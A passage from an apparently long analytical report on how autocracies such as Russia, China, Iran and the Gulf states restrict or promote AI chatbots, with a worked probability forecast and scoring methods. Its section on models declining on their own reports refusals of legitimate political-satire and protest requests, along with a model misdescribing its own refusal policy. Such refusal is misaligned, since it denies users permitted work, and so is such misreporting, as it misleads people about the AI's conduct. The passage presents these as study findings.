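Russia's range is 0 to 2 because the best measurements are old and inconsistent. They come from 2024 tests that found patchy blocking of Meta's Llama site. OpenAI does not serve Russia, so the government has had less need to block ChatGPT. Russian officials are still promoting AI.

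Russia's campaign against VPNs may matter more than any rule on AI. If the digital ministry succeeds in blocking 95% of them, Russians will lose their usual route to foreign chatbots, and a forecaster who searched only for AI laws would miss the change.

Iran reached level 3 with its wartime shutdown, when most people lost foreign AI services along with nearly everything else online. The government was restricting the whole network, so the shutdown is weak evidence about whether it fears AI in particular. Iran's code for December is uncertain because it depends on how much access the authorities have restored. The national AI platform that officials presented in 2025 suggests they wanted a domestic substitute.

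Vietnam lets people use ChatGPT, and its general AI law took effect in March 2026. It scores 0 or 1 depending on whether officials use that law, or older rules on online speech, to control chatbots' political answers. Given how Vietnam handles Facebook, officials are more likely to press suppliers to change answers than to block chatbots, and that pressure would be harder for an outsider to detect.

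### The Gulf and the closed states

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are the clearest examples of autocracies openly promoting AI. Abu Dhabi's government research institute has published its open-weight Falcon models since 2023. In 2025, Saudi Arabia launched Humain, a state-owned AI company chaired by the crown prince. Both states already punish people for criticizing their rulers, whether or not AI helped write the criticism, so they may see little need for a separate rule on AI. A range of 0 to 1 allows for any content controls they have not publicized.

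Saudi Arabia was far more cautious about the internet than it has been about AI. It kept the internet from the public until it had filters, whereas AI arrived over a network that the state already controlled.

North Korea gets level 4 because its public can reach only a closed domestic network. The government restricted access long before chatbots existed, so the code mostly reflects its fear of the internet. The government has not rejected AI for its own use. In 2025, state media showed Kim Jong Un inspecting drones that it said used AI.

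Eritrea is also closed, and it is poor. OpenAI offers its service there, but hardly anyone is online, so the government could stay at level 0 for years because too few people use AI to make a rule necessary.

### When models decline on their own

A regime might not need to block foreign models if their makers had already trained them to avoid offending it. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested whether models refuse requests more often when the target is a repressive government.

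In March 2026, the Board put seven requests to ten models from six companies. The targets were leaders and institutions in five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that generally do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The researchers repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 responses. They wrote in English from an Australian internet address, so no local law required the models to refuse.

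When asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused an average of 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones, but the rates varied widely.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
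| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The models generally refused requests for flyers, which had the most to do with collective action, more often than requests for limericks. One Gemini 3 Pro response cited Thailand's laws against insulting the king. A Claude Sonnet 4 response stated that it did not make flyers against any world leader, but the model then made flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles. A model's account of its own reasons is unreliable, and the Board could not determine what caused the pattern.

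Taiwan protects free speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, and Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests about it. Models may therefore not just absorb repressive laws but also avoid places involved in tense international disputes, whatever their laws. The study's table on Taiwan gives Gemini 3 Flash a 25% refusal rate, which contradicts the zero above. The table probably swaps the Google and DeepSeek rows, because each company's figures there match the other's overall rates.

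The models did not consistently favor autocrats. When asked for a yes-or-no opinion, they refused 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive governments. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive ones. They were also less likely to answer that there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones, but often because protesting there is dangerous.

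Governments can also influence models without asking. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report on the Board's study, describes separate research by American university researchers, published in Nature in May, which found that models can pick up a government's views from state-influenced text in other languages. ChatGPT answered that China is generally not considered a democracy when asked in English, but that it depends on the definition when asked in Chinese. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately influenced models in this way.

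None of this gives a worried ruler much protection. China's standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions, while the models in the Board's study, which are now several generations old, refused an average of 34%. Two of the ten refused nothing, so anyone refused by another model could switch to one of those. A foreign company can also change its model's behavior in the next update without consulting the ruler.

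Voluntary refusals could still affect what less anxious governments do, because they slightly lower the risk of an open market (p′ in the inequality) without making the ruler give anything up. A government that already leans toward tolerance would then have a little less reason to block foreign chatbots, but one as demanding as China's would still want control over the supplier.

### Compared with the internet

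Content rules came sooner for AI than for the internet. China had binding rules for chatbots within nine months of ChatGPT's release, but took about four years to block YouTube permanently. Russia adopted its internet blacklist about eight years after a tenth of its people had come online. Some of this speed comes from experience rather than greater fear.

China's lasting blocks on social media followed riots and sensitive anniversaries, but its AI rules followed the release of a product, and its rules for humanlike chatbots followed the rapid growth of companion apps. Saudi Arabia's early internet filters are a closer precedent for the AI rules. Forecasters trying to predict the next Chinese AI rule should therefore watch for new kinds of product as well as protests.

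None of these governments is known to have rationed AI to selected citizens, as Cuba did with the internet, or to have shut off only chatbots during a protest or an election. Iran's shutdown cut off chatbots along with other online services. China's rules don't specifically address agents that could help people organize. So far, regulators have mostly treated AI as a new source of speech, which they already knew how to censor.

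There is also no confirmed case of an autocracy limiting its AI's capabilities because its rulers feared losing power. China filters training data, which could slightly weaken a model, but it also fails models that refuse too many questions and exempts private research. The legal experts' proposal to withhold the most sensitive models from the public comes closest, but it appears to be aimed at national security.

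That absence is weak evidence. The table covers six autocracies, excluding North Korea. Even if they were a random sample, finding no case among six would be compatible with a true rate as high as 39%. The sample is not random, because large and well-documented countries are easier to study. A government could also privately ask a company to hold back a model, and outsiders might never know. The clearest public sign would be a rule that kept a powerful model from ordinary citizens but let companies and officials use it, with wording about social mobilization instead of hacking or foreign rivals.

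## Making and scoring a forecast

Russia's government has blocked most of the foreign messaging apps its citizens used, but in June 2026 it dropped a plan that could have led to a ban on foreign AI models. This mixed evidence makes Russia a better example for a forecast than China, which already blocks ChatGPT. The forecast below estimates the chance that Russia will block public access to leading foreign AI models on political grounds by the end of 2028.

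### What would count as a block

This question is harder to answer because AI companies also restrict access themselves. OpenAI does not serve Russia, and CNews' *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off up to 90% of Russian accounts under its new rules. A Russian user's inability to open Claude is therefore not evidence of the Kremlin's intentions.

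A failed connection can be mistaken for a government block. In October 2026, Iranians who opened ChatGPT began to see a message that their country was not supported. According to a report on Gooya News (2026), a Persian-language site, OpenAI had always barred Iranians, but Iran's communications ministry had been routing traffic around the restriction. Someone testing ChatGPT from Tehran would have found that it had stopped working, even though the state had been helping people reach it.

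The Russian question should therefore resolve Yes only if both of these conditions hold:

- For at least 30 consecutive days ending by December 31, 2028, Russian networks stop most users from reaching at least two of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they cut the connection before it gets to the company's servers.
- Two coders, working separately with the ranking of evidence set out earlier, both find a political motive. "Unclear" counts as No.

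### The evidence on Russia

In March 2026, Osborn reported for Reuters that Russia's digital ministry had published draft rules that would let the government ban or restrict foreign AI tools. The rules would have required models with more than 500,000 daily users to keep Russians' data in Russia for three years. Western companies had refused similar demands before.

Russian lawyers and businesses heavily criticized the draft (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026, *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*), and by June a narrower bill had replaced it. Izvestia's *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (2026) reports that the final version leaves businesses free to choose their models. The bill also allows foreign AI already in use in sensitive fields to remain until 2032 if the data stay in Russia.

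The law took effect on September 1. It mainly offers Russian developers state support, and possibly protected markets, if their models meet conditions that include a test for "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The digital ministry is drafting the test with the FSB. Kuteynikov and Popovets point out that the law also covers large models offered to users in Russia from abroad, so it may apply to foreign developers.

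Five days later, ChatGPT stopped loading for people in 27 Russian regions. The Moscow Times reported that the technology site Comss had tested five connections inside Russia, and all five broke off before the request reached OpenAI. BFM.ru reported that access returned within hours. Russia's regulator had not confirmed a block and OpenAI had not reported a mass outage, according to androidinsider.ru's *Что стало с приложением ChatGPT на Android после блокировки в России* (2026). The authorities may have been testing their filters, or someone may have made a mistake.

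### Choosing a starting figure

None of the base rates from earlier technologies fits this question exactly:

- Of the autocracies that researchers tested, 82% filtered some political or social content online. That figure covers many years and includes any government that blocked even a few obscure sites, whereas the question covers two years and famous services.
- Governments disrupted the internet around 10 of 33 African elections, or 30%. Most of those elections took place in democracies, and blocking a single social network for a day was enough to count.
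- Only a few per cent of autocracies refused or rationed the internet. A Russian block on ChatGPT would be much milder, because Russian and Chinese models would still be available.

The election figure is also uncertain. Freyburg and Garbe were unsure about Ethiopia and Equatorial Guinea, where the authorities interfere with the internet so often that a disruption is hard to link to a vote. Without those two cases, the rate would be 8 in 33, or 24%. The figure may be out of date too. *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York 2026) reports that shutdowns reached a record high in 2025 and that authorities increasingly treat them as a routine response to politically sensitive periods.

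The yearly rates for filtering give a more useful range. The internet estimate, an 8% chance each year, adds up to 15% over two years. The faster rate suggested for AI, 21% a year, adds up to 38%. This forecast starts at 10 in 33, or about 30%, because that falls between the two. This figure is a judgement and may be somewhat high, because both yearly rates come from a record that includes governments that blocked very little.

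### Updating in odds

Odds compare the chance that something will happen with the chance that it won't, so 10 in 33 becomes odds of 10 to 23. Given new evidence, a forecaster estimates how much likelier that evidence would be if a block were coming than if it were not, and multiplies the odds by the result:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence, if a block is coming) / P(evidence, if no block is coming)

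Suppose 60% of governments that later block foreign AI block the main foreign messengers first, while 20% of governments that never block foreign AI block those messengers. Russia's blocks on WhatsApp and Telegram would then be three times as likely if it is going to block foreign AI as if it isn't. This triples the odds from 10:23 to 30:23, which is a probability of 30/53, or 57%.

Nobody has measured the 60% or the 20%, so the multiplier of three is an assumption. The table shows how the answer changes with different multipliers and starting figures.

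| Starting figure | Multiplier of 1.5 | Multiplier of 3 | Multiplier of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 21% | 35% | 51% |
| 30% (10 in 33) | 39% | 57% | 72% |
| 38% | 48% | 65% | 79% |

The starting probability matters about as much as the evidence. A forecaster who starts at 15% must multiply the odds by almost six to make a block more likely than not, while one who starts at 38% needs a multiplier of less than two.

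### Signs that overlap

After Russia's parliamentary election in September 2026, at least ten Russian VPN services faced a new wave of blocking, according to The Moscow Times. A forecaster might be tempted to multiply the odds by three again for the VPNs, and once more for the interruption to ChatGPT, which would give 270 to 23, or 92%.

This is a mistake because all three signs may have the same cause, a decision to cut Russians off from foreign information. A government that has blocked Telegram has to restrict VPNs to make the block work, whatever it plans to do about AI. The multiplier for the VPN campaign should come from comparing only governments that have already blocked the messengers. Among those, VPN blocking might be just 1.2 times as likely if a block on AI were coming as if it weren't. If the multiplier for the interruption to ChatGPT is also 1.2, the probability is 65% instead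 of 92%.

A simpler method is to treat related signs as one piece of evidence. The rest of this forecast uses a single multiplier of three for the messengers, the VPNs and the interruption together. The difference between 57% and 65% is smaller than the uncertainty about the starting probability.

The strongest evidence against a block is that the government dropped its plan in June. CNews reported that Russia would not force businesses onto domestic models, and m24.ru carried a statement from the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, that the new law does not ban foreign platforms. These reports all describe the same decision, so they count as one piece of evidence. If a government with no plans for a block would be twice as likely to make that decision as one planning a block, the multiplier is one half. A smaller multiplier would be hard to justify, since Russia lifted its ban on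 Telegram in 2020 and blocked it again in 2026.

Russian companies' dependence on foreign AI is harder to interpret. The Moscow Times reports that they buy access through unofficial sellers, whose number grew from almost none at the end of 2025 to 50 by August 2026. GPTunneL, a large Russian AI reseller, estimates this gray market at 100–150 million rubles a month, compared with 700 million for legal suppliers. Companies that need foreign models have a reason to lobby against a block. But if they can buy access through intermediaries, blocking the public websites might hardly affect them. This evidence gets a multiplier of one, which leaves the odds unchanged.

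The odds are now 10 × 3 to 23 × 2, or 30 to 46, which is a 39% chance of a block. The coders also have to find a political motive. Russia's interest in testing models for traditional values makes that likely, but the authorities might block the sites without explanation or cite only data protection. If the chance of a clear political motive is 80%, the final forecast is 0.39 × 0.8, or about 32%. Starting at 15% would have given 17%, and starting at 38% would have given 38%.

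### Three contrasting regimes

China has strong models of its own. Azerbaijan depends on foreign models and has had recent unrest. It blocked three social networks in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *Azerbaijan blocks TikTok, Instagram, and X amid growing protests over hijab rules*. The United Arab Emirates is rich, and its rulers look secure.

The table gives three separate forecasts for each country. A threat judgement counts if two coders find good evidence by the end of 2028 that the rulers think they could lose power because of AI. Each level 2 figure is the chance that the state blocks a leading foreign chatbot for at least 30 days, for any reason. For China, the block must still be in force at the end of 2028.

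| Country | Outcome | Chance | Event that would change it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Threat judgement | 90% | Up if protesters organize with AI agents |
| China | Level 2 | 97% | Down if a trade deal admits a censored foreign chatbot |
| China | Level 4 | 0.2% | Up if insiders use AI in a coup attempt |
| Azerbaijan | Threat judgement | 30% | Up if officials blame chatbots for protests |
| Azerbaijan | Level 2 | 11% | Up if protests grow and organizers turn to AI |
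| Azerbaijan | Level 4 | 0.5% | Up if a national internet shutdown lasts for months |
| United Arab Emirates | Threat judgement | 10% | Up if rivals for the succession compete for control of AI |
| United Arab Emirates | Level 2 | 3% | Up if a supplier refuses to remove insults to the rulers |
| United Arab Emirates | Level 4 | 0.1% | Up if an AI system the state relies on acts against it |

China's first two figures are high because it already has rules on AI that could mobilize people and already blocks ChatGPT. Its domestic models also make the block easier to maintain.

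For Azerbaijan, the earlier estimates give a 28% chance of new filtering in the year after mass protests and 8% in a typical year. Over two years that comes to 1 − 0.72 × 0.92, or 34%. If one in three such moves included a long block on a leading chatbot, the chance of a block would be about 11%. One in three is a guess, kept low because chatbots are less useful than social networks for organizing a crowd and Azerbaijan has no domestic substitute of similar quality. The government is more likely to judge frontier AI a threat than to block a chatbot, because it could pressure a supplier or punish users instead.

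The Emirati government promotes AI, and its 2010 deal with BlackBerry's maker suggests it would try to bargain with an AI supplier before blocking it. The 10% allows for fears that outsiders rarely see, such as a ruler's worry about which of his relatives controls the security services' AI.

All three level 4 figures are rough guesses. Only about 1% of autocracies refused the internet, and the one country that clearly did so refused before its public had used it. Azerbaijan's figure is the highest because a wartime or protest shutdown that lasted more than a year would count as level 4, even if the government had no particular objection to AI.

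### The Brier score

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. The forecaster writes the probability as a number p between 0 and 1 and sets o to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is

(p − o)²

so lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 means the forecaster was certain and wrong. The table scores the different figures for Russia as if each had been the final forecast.

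| Forecast | Score if Russia blocks | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 32%, the final figure | 0.462 | 0.102 |
| 50%, a coin toss | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 57%, after the first update | 0.185 | 0.325 |
| 92%, after counting signs three times | 0.006 | 0.846 |

A 57% forecast scores better than a 50% forecast if the block happens and worse if it doesn't. A 92% forecast scores very well if the block happens and very badly if it doesn't.

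Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If the true chance is 32%, someone who says 32% can expect a score of 0.32 × 0.462 + 0.68 × 0.102, or about 0.22. Someone who says 10% to sound more decisive can expect a worse score, about 0.27.

One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. A block in 2028 would not prove that 32% was too low, because events with a 32% chance should happen about a third of the time. Skill is better judged by the average score over many questions, preferably about different countries, because a single Kremlin decision could settle ten questions about Russian internet policy.

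The average also has to be compared with a benchmark. Suppose 4 of 20 autocracies block a foreign chatbot. Someone who said 20% for every country would score 0.16. A forecaster who scored 0.12 on the same countries would have cut the error by a quarter, which is evidence that they know something about the individual regimes.

The Brier score works poorly for very rare events such as level 4. If the event never happens, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% both score almost zero. If it does happen, they score 0.998 and 0.980, even though the second forecast gave it ten times the probability. A logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, separates the two much more clearly in that case.

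### How accurate are political and AI forecasts?

Political experts have a poor forecasting record. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored predictions that 284 experts had made over about two decades. On average they barely beat chance, and simple statistical rules did better. Later tournaments, funded by a US intelligence research agency from 2011, identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did considerably better than other participants. Many of the tournament questions closed within a year, so their success is weaker evidence about forecasts that run to the end of 2028.

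The superforecasters' skill did not carry over well to AI. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July.

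Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though he had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

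Other forecasts erred in the opposite direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks especially bold public predictions and reports that only one of the five settled so far came true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

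These records are compatible, because the ledger contains the most prominent predictions, while Todd looked mostly at surveys and forecasting panels. The ledger's five predictions are too few to support a general conclusion. Todd's review covers many more, but most of the errors he found have a single cause, faster progress than expected, so they are not independent.

For forecasts about autocracies, Todd's findings mainly affect estimates of when AI will gain new abilities. A forecaster might expect a government to become alarmed once AI agents can run a protest campaign, and agents may be able to do this sooner than most panels expect. The government may not respond any sooner, though. Todd notes that most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and rulers may also be slow to react to abilities they have not seen anyone use.

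No one seems to have kept a scored record of forecasts about which governments will restrict AI. Until one exists, a forecaster has little basis for going above 90% or below 10% on a question like the Russian one, where the evidence is mixed. More extreme figures make sense when a policy is already in force, as in China, or when almost no government has ever taken the step being forecast.

### Common errors

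*Reasoning from China alone.* Forecasters who make this mistake give every autocracy a high chance of blocking foreign chatbots. China loses little by blocking them because it has some of the best models in the world. Even Russia's larger companies rely on Chinese work. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that Yandex built one of its models on the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. Forecasters can check for this mistake by removing China from the evidence and seeing how much the forecast changes.

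*Taking official reasons at face value* means the motive code records only what the government says its motive is. Russia's digital ministry said its March proposals would protect citizens from "covert manipulation and discriminatory algorithms", while Osborn noted that they would probably benefit Sberbank and Yandex. Small Wars Journal's *AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security Logic* (2026) traces the proposals to a military doctrine that treats citizens' values as a battlefield, and links the doctrine's origins to the protests of 2011–12. It would be just as careless to assume that every official reason is false, because foreign chatbots do send users' data abroad.

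A forecaster who records no restriction because they found no law can miss quiet restrictions. Nobody announced the interruption to ChatGPT in September, and it would not have appeared in a database of legislation. Rød and Weidmann point out that censorship can deter people without being complete or constant. A question that requires a 30-day block will therefore miss some effective measures, so it helps to ask a second question about shorter interruptions.

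It is a mistake to treat AI adoption as evidence that a regime does not fear AI, because a forecaster would then conclude that any government with an ambitious AI strategy sees little threat. Iran's communications ministry helped people reach ChatGPT in the same year that the state cut off almost all foreign internet traffic. Russia sets targets for AI adoption while its security service helps design a test of what models may output.

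Hindsight makes the evidence for an outcome look obvious. In March 2026, a Russian ban on foreign AI seemed to be on its way, but by the end of June it was easy to argue that business would never have allowed it. The sign of this error is an explanation that would have fit the opposite result equally well. Forecasters can guard against it by writing down the probability, the date, the starting figure and every multiplier before they know the outcome. Todd could measure how far off he had been on FrontierMath only because he had recorded the 32%.
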